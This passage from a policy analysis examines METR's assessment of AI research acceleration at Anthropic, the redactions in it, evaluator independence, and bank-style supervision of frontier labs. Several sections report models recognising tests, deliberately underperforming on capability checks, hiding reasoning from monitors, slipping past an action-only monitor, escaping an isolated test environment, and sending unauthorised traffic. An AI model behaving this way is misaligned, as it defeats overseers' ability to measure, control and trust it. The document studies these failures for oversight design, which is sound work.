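METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR worked from records and interviews and neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. It therefore measured Anthropic's progress mainly with results from tests Anthropic had run, though it could question how the company interpreted them.

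The data on newer, unreleased models still made a lasting acceleration more plausible. Mowshowitz notes that the recent gains in released models alone could be explained as a single jump with Mythos, followed by progress at the old speed. METR could put a model that never went on sale on the same timeline as the released ones because it learned when each model had become available to most of Anthropic's staff.

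#### The estimate

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. The team said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The benchmark evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. METR compared how fast that number rose before and after October 2025. A ratio of 1.9 means that if the number rose by 10 points a year before that date, it rose by 19 points a year afterward.

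| Estimate | Current speed divided by earlier speed |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, with other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty in the main result. It allows for errors in each model's score, but not for METR's choice of which models to include. The result also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed. An index like this has no natural unit, so ten points near the top of the scale may not represent the same progress as ten points lower down. Different assumptions gave results from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well.

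METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks than Anthropic does. Two other problems affect the whole analysis. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like acceleration, and the best models now get nearly everything right on many of the tests.

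The public numbers show that Anthropic has probably sped up, but not that its speed has doubled. METR also relied on evidence that it could not publish.

#### How much of it was AI?

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but stressed its uncertainty. On that estimate, if Anthropic now works at twice its old speed, it would work at roughly 1.2 times the old speed without the additional help from AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. Other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and one employee thought hiring mattered most.

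One researcher said in an interview that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now try far more. In informal Slack polls, the company's staff said on average that the best internally deployed model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the answers were accurate, research as a whole may have sped up by less, because an experiment that takes minutes to write may still have to wait for computing time, and many experiments lead nowhere.

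According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human involvement, though researchers saw "signs of life". Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to the acceleration continuing over the next year.

### What Anthropic removed

Readers cannot check much of the evidence behind evaluators' published conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", though METR could still state its main conclusions about risk.

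The missing material includes important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much training methods have improved), forecasts, and details of possible bottlenecks. Readers can learn that METR saw no serious bottleneck but can't check its reasoning, even though this finding is the most informative about what could happen next.

#### Which rules applied?

The November assessment did not follow the redaction rules that Anthropic announced in October, which allow it to redact only information in predefined categories. METR says Anthropic could redact "any non-public information" from the assessment. The same right applied to METR's review of the August risk report, which came out on the same day.

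The assessment appeared three weeks after Anthropic announced the narrower rules in October, but it does not test them. METR had begun the work two months before the announcement, so the two sides had probably already agreed on the terms.

The narrower rules might not have changed much. In its October announcement, Anthropic gives "compute or training information" as an example of material too commercially sensitive to publish. If the categories include such information, Anthropic could still have removed much of the same evidence. A better test will be whether Anthropic removes less from METR's next major report.

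#### METR's right to disclose redactions

METR had negotiated the right to reveal that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended significantly on the missing material. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although some items were hard to describe without disclosing confidential information.

Without such a right, a company could remove the strongest evidence and leave a report that looked complete but weak. Because METR had this right, readers at least know that its case rests on more than the public benchmarks. Mowshowitz takes this to mean that the private case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. That may be right, but publishing everything might not have settled the question. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations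 were unsure how to put it together.

#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, made the same argument on X, according to an Associated Press report that Brinsa cites. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made those conclusions harder to check. METR recorded Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it, and said that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

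Anthropic has a point, because a detailed account of what sped up its research would be useful to every competitor and could make the race between labs worse. Giving outsiders sensitive information is also a security risk. METR reported two security incidents of its own in August. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other they probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they got no sensitive information.

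But these are reasons to keep the evidence from the public and competitors, not from a government body that can keep it confidential. Bank examiners' findings are mostly confidential too, but their agency can read them in full. Neither California's nor New York's law requires Anthropic to give any agency the unredacted assessment. Mowshowitz would like Congress to see it and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion to subpoena the company.

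#### The check that Anthropic cancelled

METR had also planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check partway through the project, before METR had reached any conclusion.

The cancelled check is more worrying than the redactions, because somebody outside the company has at least seen the redacted evidence and can say which conclusion it supports. Nobody outside Anthropic has checked how it divides its computing power, so the public has only the company's word on how much goes to safety. METR could disclose that the check had been cancelled but could not require it to go ahead.

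### Two versions of the August risk report

Anthropic wrote a public and a private version of its August 2026 risk report, and METR read both. According to the public version, AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic said it was less confident about this than before because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in the models (Benzinga, 2026).

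Brinsa writes that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a value of 1.97 for one leading indicator in the private version. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

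The public statement was accurate, since the central estimate was below two. But a reader could not tell from it whether Anthropic's estimate was 1.3 or 1.97. With so much uncertainty, the difference between 1.97 and 2 means very little, yet the public wording made it sound important.

Anthropic's factor of two and METR's later estimate of two also measure different things. Anthropic compared its speed with what it would be without AI. METR compared the speed in October 2026 with that of an earlier period, when researchers already had some help from AI, and counted every cause of the increase. METR's estimate therefore doesn't prove that Anthropic's August statement was wrong.

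METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which is meant to alert the company before automated research becomes dangerous. In November, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't stating its official finding, went further and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy (quoted by Mowshowitz).

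A company that judges whether it has crossed its own threshold has an obvious incentive to say no. METR couldn't overrule Anthropic's answer, but it could tell the public that the private evidence was closer to the threshold than the public wording suggested. Anthropic had the right to redact the private wording but let METR publish the comparison, which counts in its favour.

### Is METR independent?

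*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Presenting the arrangement as comparable to bank supervision therefore looks to Gyges like an attempt to avoid real oversight. The essay appeared in September, after Amodei's promise but before the October terms or METR's assessment.

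#### Closeness

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies, and that it works in Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some lab employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it had to meet the legal standards for accountants. An auditor who had lived with or dated someone at the audited company, for instance, would normally have a conflict of interest.

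One member of METR's team for the November assessment had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this conflict of interest and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. The one-year wait for senior bank examiners is meant to prevent conflicts like this.

METR doesn't seem to depend on Anthropic's money. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But it needs access to companies, and acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions. An evaluator in this position might soften a finding without being asked.

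METR's record is some evidence against this. METR said publicly that Anthropic's February evidence was inadequate, that the August wording could have been more informative, and that Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence in November. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, so it probably wasn't just looking for confirmation of its own views. But outsiders would not know about any criticism METR decided to leave out.

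#### Staff

Six people can't watch everything a frontier lab does, but the SEC's three monitors at Bear Stearns noticed the danger there, and METR learned a lot with a small team. More staff would let METR check more, perhaps by running Anthropic's tests itself, but wouldn't give it any power to act on what it found.

#### Authority

Gyges is most convincing on this point. Anthropic invited METR, could decline its requests, and cancelled a check that METR had planned. METR can't require Anthropic to withdraw a model, take away its permissions or repair a monitor. The SEC's voluntary programme had a similar weakness.

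Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Until a law gives evaluators a right of access, the main penalty they can impose on a lab is bad publicity. A lab that cut off METR after a critical report would attract attention, especially because the White House Accord commits its signatories to working with outside auditors or evaluators. A lab could more easily decline individual requests, as long as few people noticed.

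### Evaluators and bank examiners

An embedded evaluator has the advantage over a bank examiner of being able to criticise the company in public. Examiners can demand far more, but they work mostly in secret. METR disclosed the limits of its November work within a week of finishing it.

| | Resident bank examiner in the US | Embedded evaluator at an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | A public supervisor assigns examiners under federal law | The lab invites an organisation and agrees terms with it |
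| Pay | The supervisor pays | METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, but received free tokens |
| Access | All the affairs of the bank, with testimony under oath | What the lab agrees to; Anthropic could decline METR's requests |
| Publication | Findings are confidential; formal orders are normally public | Evaluators publish findings; the lab can redact, and OpenAI can ask for a delay |
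| Removal | The bank can't dismiss an examiner | The lab can end the access |
| Power to compel | Subpoenas, binding orders, fines and the removal of managers | None |

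## Where does the comparison between bank models and frontier models break down?

An AI lab's relationship with an outside supervisor is much like that of a bank that uses its own risk model. The lab benefits if its model's risk looks low, because it can then keep using its best research tool. It guards the model as a trade secret and keeps changing it. It also knows far more about the model than outsiders do, and Apollo Research doubts that outsiders could ever learn as much about a training run as the people who ran it.

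These similarities are good reasons to borrow independent validation, notice of material changes and resident examiners from banking. But AI labs lack two things that supervisors also rely on when they approve a bank's own risk model: a risk estimate they can check against later losses, and capital to cover the loss if the estimate is wrong.

### A number that losses can check

Banks can test their value at risk (VaR) estimates against actual trading results about 250 times a year. When Anthropic rates a catastrophic risk as "very low", almost nothing short of the catastrophe could clearly prove the rating wrong. The LessWrong essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* notes that AI has no agreed measure of risk comparable to VaR.

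Suppose a lab estimates the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 per year. If that estimate is right, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 0.999^10, or 99.0%. If the true risk is ten times higher, the chance is still 90.4%. A supervisor who has seen ten years without a catastrophe has therefore learned almost nothing about which figure is correct.

The same reasoning gives an upper limit on a failure rate. If each of n independent trials fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

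(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The approximation is poor for very small n, so the table uses the exact formula.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 (one lab for ten years) | 26% |
| 50 (five labs for ten years) | 5.8% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% |
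| 3,000 | 0.10% |

To support a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 from experience alone, five labs would have to run for 600 years without a catastrophe.

A lab can collect trials much faster by testing for a specific behaviour. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule of three to sets of prompts that testers use to provoke harmful answers. A model that gives a harmful answer to 1 in 1,000 prompts has a 73% chance of giving none in a set of 313. Testers would need about 3,000 prompts to reduce that chance to 5%, and the largest of the eight sets reviewed has 2,100. At the same failure rate, a model that does a million tasks a week would fail about 1,000 times a week.

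The trials have to be independent too. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) looked at developers' reports of zero or near-zero results. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, while an Anthropic result was a count of tasks, each attempted 30 times. Neither count can simply replace n in the formula. If a developer reports 0% without the number of trials, readers can't calculate a bound.

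*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes a way to bound the chance that the next test will reveal a failure nobody has seen before. Testers can stop once this chance is low enough, without fixing the number of tests in advance. In the simplest case, however, the method assumes that all inputs are independent draws from the same distribution. A lab can't rely on that assumption if it gives its model new tools and harder work every month, because earlier tests may not represent later use.

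No bank can observe the once-in-a-thousand-years loss behind the capital requirement for loans, so the Basel Committee's formula extrapolates to it from an ordinary default rate. No accepted formula converts a rate of minor AI incidents into a probability of catastrophe. The closest precedent in banking may be operational risk, where the largest losses were so rare that the Committee stopped using banks' own models to set capital requirements. That is a strong argument against basing any requirement on a lab's own estimate of catastrophic risk.

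Minor incidents are still worth counting. A supervisor could track how often a lab's models attempt actions that staff haven't authorised and treat a rising rate as a warning, but somebody has to understand the warning. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's engineers noticed some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026, two months before an audit revealed how serious it was.

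### What could do the work of capital?

If a bank's model is wrong, the bank's capital absorbs the loss even if nobody finds the error. A lab could hold capital or buy insurance to compensate the victims of a small accident, but money can't make up for a catastrophe that kills thousands of people. Any substitute for capital has to prevent or limit the harm.

#### Safety margins

A lab could treat every model as more dangerous than its tests suggest, much as the 1996 Basel rules multiplied a bank's average VaR by three. For example, it could apply the safeguards meant for the next level of capability. This would protect against moderate measurement errors, but not against dangers the tests don't measure.

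It is also hard to decide how large the margin should be. METR thought Anthropic's progress could plausibly have sped up by a factor of anywhere from 1.3 to 3. A margin covering this whole range might require the lab to act as if it had already reached the dangerous level.

#### Early thresholds

An early threshold requires the lab to act before its models become dangerous. This gives the lab time, but less when models improve quickly. Unlike capital, which absorbs losses by itself, a threshold only helps if the lab notices that it has crossed it, admits this and acts. Anthropic and METR have already disagreed about how close Anthropic's models were to one of the company's thresholds, despite having seen much of the same evidence.

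#### Limits on permissions

Limits on a model's permissions are the closest equivalent to bank capital, because they can restrict the damage whatever causes the model to fail. If a model can only propose code for engineers to approve, it can't launch a bad training run by itself. The lab can set such a limit without estimating the probability of failure. The OCC's November framework similarly lets a bank classify its uses of AI by factors such as their possible consequences rather than by technical sophistication, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026).

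These limits burden the lab every day, as capital requirements burden a bank, so staff will want to loosen them. Unlike capital requirements, they can also fail because the model gets around them. OpenAI's models got out of an isolated test environment that was meant to limit what they could reach. Anthropic has conceded that limited permissions alone can't rule out sabotage. A model that is only allowed to write code can still write code with a hidden flaw, and the limit then works only if the engineer reviewing the code catches it.

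A lab should probably use all of these, but it can't count them as independent layers of protection. If it has badly underestimated a model, the margin will be too small, the model may cross the threshold unnoticed, and the permissions will be too generous.

### A model that can recognise a test

A VaR model calculates the same number whether or not an examiner is watching. The bank's staff may behave differently in front of an examiner, but the examiner can question them under oath, and trading losses will eventually show up in the accounts.

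Some frontier models can detect when they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and may change their behaviour as a result. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model with this ability that can also deceive people could appear harmless in tests and act differently in real use.

This poses a different problem for supervisors than a dishonest lab does. An honest lab could be fooled by its own model, and an independent validator who repeated the lab's tests would be fooled in the same way.

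#### The findings of December 2026

On 2 December, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. It draws on the institute's pre-release tests of frontier models. Taylor and colleagues call an AI agent more "monitorable" the more reliably a monitor can catch its misbehaviour. Many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

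The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that newer models can solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning and are better at leaving something out of their written reasoning when told to. It also reports that, in a simulation with weak containment, newer models were more likely than older ones to get past a monitor that saw only their actions. In almost every run of one pre-release test, a model considered whether it was being evaluated.

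These results are less alarming than they may sound, partly because a model that wonders whether it is being tested hasn't necessarily decided to behave differently. The researchers also told the models to hide their reasoning or escape, so the results show what the models can do but not how often they would do it unprompted. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to conceal or takes a lot of reasoning, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

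OpenAI, too, expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent, according to *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026). The paper calls monitorability "a core pillar" of the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. A bank supervisor would be uneasy about a model whose backtest became less reliable with each new version.

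#### What this does to the arithmetic

Suppose a lab runs 3,000 tests without a failure, which gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the model's failure rate. Suppose also that the model recognises 95% of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 150 tests measure how it behaves when it thinks its actions are real, and they give an upper bound of 2%, twenty times higher. In practice, the testers wouldn't know the 95% figure, so they couldn't make this correction.

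More tests of the same kind are therefore a poor remedy. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have deeper access, including to a model's internal workings. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, argues that outside evaluators lack the access and time to test rigorously. Records of real work may also be more informative than staged tests, because there is no test for the model to recognise. For example, monitored use of Mythos Preview revealed behaviours that Anthropic's 24-hour review had missed. This is a reason to prefer an examiner who can read the logs all year to one who tests the model before approval.

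### Too little time and too few people

Until October, a bank in the euro area could wait 12 to 18 months for the ECB to approve a material change to a credit model. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview six weeks after its staff began using it. If an AI supervisor worked at the ECB's old pace, the lab might well replace the model before the supervisor reached a decision.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) analysed a framework that would require the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate a model before release, but would let the developer release it if CAISI missed a deadline. If CAISI had too few staff to finish in time, models could be released without a completed evaluation.

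Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that labs publish two figures for every new generation of models: how long it took to build, and how long an independent team took to complete a review defined in advance. They don't say that either figure should be smaller, because the length of a review doesn't determine its quality. They worry more about what they call "review debt", which builds up when a lab starts the next generation before anyone has dealt with the open questions about the last one. Their proposal takes "principles, not thresholds" from banking, which seems right because nobody has the data to set a threshold.

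Supervising the labs would not take very many people. According to the LessWrong essay, the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest bank groups in 2014, and three to six American companies are at the frontier of AI. At the same ratio, the labs would need between 45 and 120 supervisors. The ECB used about 100 people just for its review of banks' models.

Finding qualified people will be harder. According to CFR's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, no institution, public or private, has evaluated frontier models at scale. The labs also pay far more than governments. Peter Wills, a legal scholar who supports bank-style supervision, accepts in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* that the gap in pay and expertise could make supervisors too deferential. He hopes public service and real decision-making power will attract good people anyway.

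Supervisors may not need the same skills as the labs' own researchers. Apollo Research points out that understanding how scheming emerges probably takes different expertise from building models, and that outside specialists could work across several developers. Banking also has a shortage of skilled supervisors, though a milder one. Silicon Valley Bank's early examinations were thinly staffed, even though far more people understand bonds than frontier models.

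### Nuclear plants and drug trials

Supervisors in other industries also act before anything is sold. Stix and colleagues reviewed the rules for seven kinds of product or research, including dangerous biological agents, new pesticides and experimental aircraft. Besides risk assessments and disclosure, they found recurring limits on who may use the material inside the organisation and for what purpose. Bank supervision offers less guidance on such limits, because using a bank's risk model isn't dangerous in the way that using a toxin is.

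Kwon and Casper note that federal inspectors work on site at American nuclear plants and see monitoring data in real time. The danger comes from operating the plant, whether or not it sells any electricity, so running a plant is more like deploying a model internally than launching a product.

Core damage in nuclear reactors is also too rare to count, so engineers estimate its frequency by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, for which they have data. A lab could try something similar with its monitors, access controls and human reviewers. But the method is least reliable when one cause can disable several safeguards together, and a model trying to avoid detection could do that.

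Drug companies must send the US Food and Drug Administration their trial plans and results before and during testing. Early notice is the useful part for AI, since a regulator can't ask questions about a model it doesn't know exists. *Certified Safe* (2024) goes further and argues for full approval regulation, partly because AI developers follow a standard process with natural points for a regulator to step in. That reasoning is plausible for a release but less so for internal deployment. A drug is supposed to remain the same substance throughout a trial, but a lab can keep changing a model it uses internally, and the model's tools, without fixed checkpoints.

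### Is banking the wrong model altogether?

The Leap Blog (2026) argues that traditional model supervision suits AI badly, because the technology changes constantly and supervisors have no clear object to inspect. It also argues that if supervisors insisted on more documentation, firms would choose AI models that are easy to document over better ones. But the post is about banks that rent their AI from other companies. A lab owns the model, its weights and its logs, so it can show a supervisor much more. The criticism about the speed of change still applies to labs.

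*Experts Everywhere* (2026), a personal blog, attacks a proposal by Wharton business school professors to supervise AI labs the way banks are supervised. It objects to handing the job to yet another body of experts, so the objection would apply equally to a nuclear or drug regulator.

Daniel Tarullo, a former Federal Reserve governor, asks in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026) whether supervision works well enough for banks. Three of the four largest bank failures in American history happened in spring 2023, when regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic. If supervisors with full access and legal powers couldn't get banks to fix familiar problems in time, there is little reason to expect new supervisors to do better with an unfamiliar technology.

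Wills replies that supervision combines access to information with discretion over how to act on it, and that this combination is most useful when nobody knows enough to write good rules. The LessWrong essay likewise argues that the lack of an agreed risk measure strengthens the case for flexible supervision. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, want the law to cover large AI developers rather than particular models. Under that approach, a supervisor could examine how a lab makes decisions and controls access even as its models change.

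This reply rebuts the claim that supervision needs a reliable risk model. American bank supervision dates from the Civil War, more than a century before anyone asked a supervisor to approve a VaR model. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that even earlier, the New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined its members when rumours spread and could expel those that failed.

Discretion is a weaker answer to Tarullo's question because it lets a supervisor act without a precise rule but also makes it easier to wait. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors delayed stronger action partly because its financial results still looked satisfactory, and an AI lab can look healthy for years if the danger is a rare catastrophe. Supervisors could act more confidently on facts they can check today, such as which models are running, what permissions they have, and whether the logs are complete. An examiner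 could have found Anthropic's eleven-month filter failure through this kind of check, without estimating any probabilities.

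## When should supervision begin, and what should a lab report?

The law has to define which companies and models it covers before a supervisor can check which models a lab is running. Supervision that began only when a model was released would start too late. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay on the AI Futures Notes blog, argues that once a model is capable of taking over, there will be strong pressure to release it, from competition and perhaps from the model itself. That is an extreme case, but waiting for release would also leave months of ordinary internal use unsupervised.

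AI laws usually begin with a threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and gives companies above that value more scrutiny. Regulators can rarely measure the danger itself, so they have to choose a quantity they can measure.

### Five possible triggers

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | How a lab could stay under it | Can an outsider verify it? |
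|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Large new models, before anyone uses them | Models that gain ability from better methods or longer reasoning | Build on an existing model | Partly, from chip and cloud records |
| Compute spent running the model | Heavy use, whatever the lab calls it | A small team doing dangerous work | Split the use among several versions | Partly, from the same records |
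| Measured capability | Dangerous models, however the lab trained them | Dangers that nobody tests for | Skip the test, or train the model to pass it | Yes, if outsiders can run their own tests |
| Kind of use | High-stakes work, such as building the next model | Theft of a model that does only routine work | Call the work an experiment | With difficulty, from logs and interviews |
| Permissions | Models that can do damage directly | Harm through people who trust the model's output | Let the model direct another one that has more permissions | Yes, by inspecting access controls |

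#### Compute

A lab knows roughly how much computing power a training run will need before it starts, so a threshold based on training compute can alert a supervisor months before anyone uses the model. LawAI, a think tank that works on AI law, prefers training compute to thresholds based on the developer because compute is clear, measurable and verifiable, though it accepts that any threshold will go out of date. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations within months.

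Training compute has also become a weaker measure of capability. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists four ways to build a frontier model while staying below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more computing power when the model runs. An ability that would normally take 10²⁶ training operations might take only 10²⁴ if the model reasons for longer or tries many answers. California's threshold doesn't count the computing power a lab uses to run a model.

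Kwon and Casper suggest a limit on that second quantity, added up over the model's life. It would be harder to game than a definition of "deployment", and would also limit how long thieves could target a model before its developer had to comply. But it may not track risk. Running a model takes about two operations per token for each parameter, or weight, that it uses. Suppose a model uses 500 billion parameters, and 2,000 employees each have agents that process 50 million tokens a day:

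2 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10⁷) × 2,000 = 10²³ operations a day

The lab would reach a limit of 10²⁵ in 100 days. Ten researchers using the model at the same rate to design the next training run would take about 55 years to reach it.

#### Capability

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. This definition covers an efficient model that a compute threshold would miss. However, it can miss a system whose training data makes it dangerous in one area even though it does poorly on general tests.

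A capability trigger also works only if someone tests the model. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay by a co-author of the IAPS proposal discussed below, warns that labs may never test some versions they make only for safety research. A model that recognises a test may also deliberately do badly on it, and so stay below the threshold even if the lab is honest.

#### Use and permissions

Kwon and Casper would also consider whether the company relies on a model's work, whether the model can reach sensitive infrastructure, and whether it has fewer safeguards than usual. These criteria are closer to the actual danger, and they would cover a model that helps build its successor even if the lab called the project research. But a model can go from an experiment to a tool that everyone relies on without a clear starting date.

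Permissions are easier to check. An examiner can look up whether a model's account can launch a training run, and can test this by trying to launch one. The rule would have to cover indirect permissions, because some labs connect models so that one selects which others to call. A model that can't launch a training run itself may be able to call one that can.

#### Combining them

The most workable arrangement is to decide which companies to supervise based on compute, and which models need a detailed report based on how they are used and what permissions they have. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, covers developers that have trained or begun to train a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Its obligations apply to both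 internal and external use. The spending test keeps small developers out, but it would also exclude one that had found a much cheaper way to build a dangerous model, so a regulator would need the power to add companies.

Maheshwari and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), propose requiring a report on an individual model if it is riskier than anything the company has released, because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or comes from a new training method that makes misalignment harder to rule out. The lab would then not have to report on every minor tool. But a company could raise the reporting threshold for its internal models by releasing a riskier product. A fixed list of dangerous uses and permissions that always require a report would prevent that.

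If such a system has no valid safety case, IAPS wants a comprehensive report within 14 days. For Mythos Preview, that would have meant a report by 10 March, four weeks before the public announcement. A lab reporting quarterly could have waited until after the announcement. Stix and colleagues would have companies share a system card with the relevant government agencies before internal use begins.

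### What a report should contain

California and New York require summaries of internal risk but let the company decide most of what goes in them. Under the more detailed IAPS proposal, the lab would assess the means, motive and opportunity of two sources of harm, a misbehaving model and a malicious employee. A model's means are its abilities, including the ability to act covertly. Evidence about its motive comes from tests and from its behaviour in real use, and its opportunity depends on permissions and monitoring.

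Maheshwari and colleagues expect the argument that a model lacks the means to do harm to be the first to weaken as models improve. A lab whose only argument is "the model can't do this yet" should therefore report what it will rely on once the model can.

#### Models, permissions and safeguards

The report should start with a list of all the models in use, because a supervisor can't judge whether the lab picked the right model for detailed analysis without seeing the others. For the detailed analysis itself, IAPS would let a lab concentrate on its highest-risk system and explain why the argument extends to similar ones, which is sensible. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends a full inventory, including models built for internal tasks such as monitoring, "helpful-only" versions, and "model organisms", which researchers deliberately train to misbehave. It notes that Anthropic's February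 risk report grouped models under a common name. A version of Claude Opus 4.6 without safeguards could therefore appear in the same category as the version on sale.

For each important model, the lab would describe what staff use it for, especially in decisions about training runs, computing power and release. It would state whether the model can run commands or change code, how much of its code goes into production without human review, and whether it can increase its own access. The lab would also report how many employees and contractors have each level of access, including how many can use versions with fewer safeguards.

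IAPS suggests several ways to show how far AI has taken over research. A lab could report how much computing power goes to experiments that AI designed, or compare what it spends on running models for research with what it pays researchers. These figures are harder to distort than the results of a staff survey. ARI's blueprint would also require developers to disclose auditable measures of automated research every quarter. The proposal comes as Jay Clayton's federal task force is shaping the government's relationship with developers, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*.

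#### Monitoring coverage

A lab should report what its monitors look for, how often they run, what share of the model's work they cover and who reads the alerts. It should also report what share of known bad behaviour the monitors catch and how often they raise false alarms.

Suppose a model does a million tasks a week, 100 of them harmful. The monitor sees 80% of the tasks, catches 90% of the harmful ones it sees, and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will catch 72 harmful tasks and miss 28. Staff will also get about 8,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alert in a hundred will be real. A lab that reported only the 90% catch rate would make the system look much better than it is.

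#### Incidents and disagreements

IAPS wants a low threshold for reporting incidents. The lab would report attempts at unauthorised actions and other odd behaviour even if they had no consequences. Many of these cases fall outside the state laws' narrow definition of a critical incident. A supervisor should expect a careful lab to report more incidents than a careless one, at least at first, and shouldn't treat a high count as proof of bad practice.

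Maheshwari and colleagues also ask a lab to acknowledge uncertainty, explain missing evidence and present the strongest counterarguments to its own conclusions. But managers who want a model approved have little reason to write strong counterarguments. The report should therefore have a section for open disagreements among staff, where objectors state each objection in their own words and managers answer it.

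A supervisor should be able to learn of such doubts from the lab, not from a press report like the one in November. Some staff will be afraid to object under their own names, so they also need a way to write to the supervisor directly. Otherwise the supervisor can't tell whether an empty section means that everyone agrees or that those who disagree are afraid to say so.

### Twenty small changes

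A lab may change an internally deployed model every few days. If it judges each change separately, it may never have to report anything. Suppose it makes twenty changes, each of which improves the model by 2%:

1.02²⁰ = 1.486

The model is now about 49% better than the one the lab assessed. Kwon and Casper warn that this could happen under the EU's Code of Practice, because a lab could call each step in that improvement immaterial.

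Even an honest lab could overlook small improvements that add up to a large one. If a model solves 50% of the 449 research and engineering problems in a test like Anthropic's, a 2% relative improvement raises its score to 51%. The sampling error of a single score is about 2.4 percentage points, so staff could reasonably conclude that nothing had changed. After twenty such improvements, the score would be 74%, a rise far too large to be explained by sampling error.

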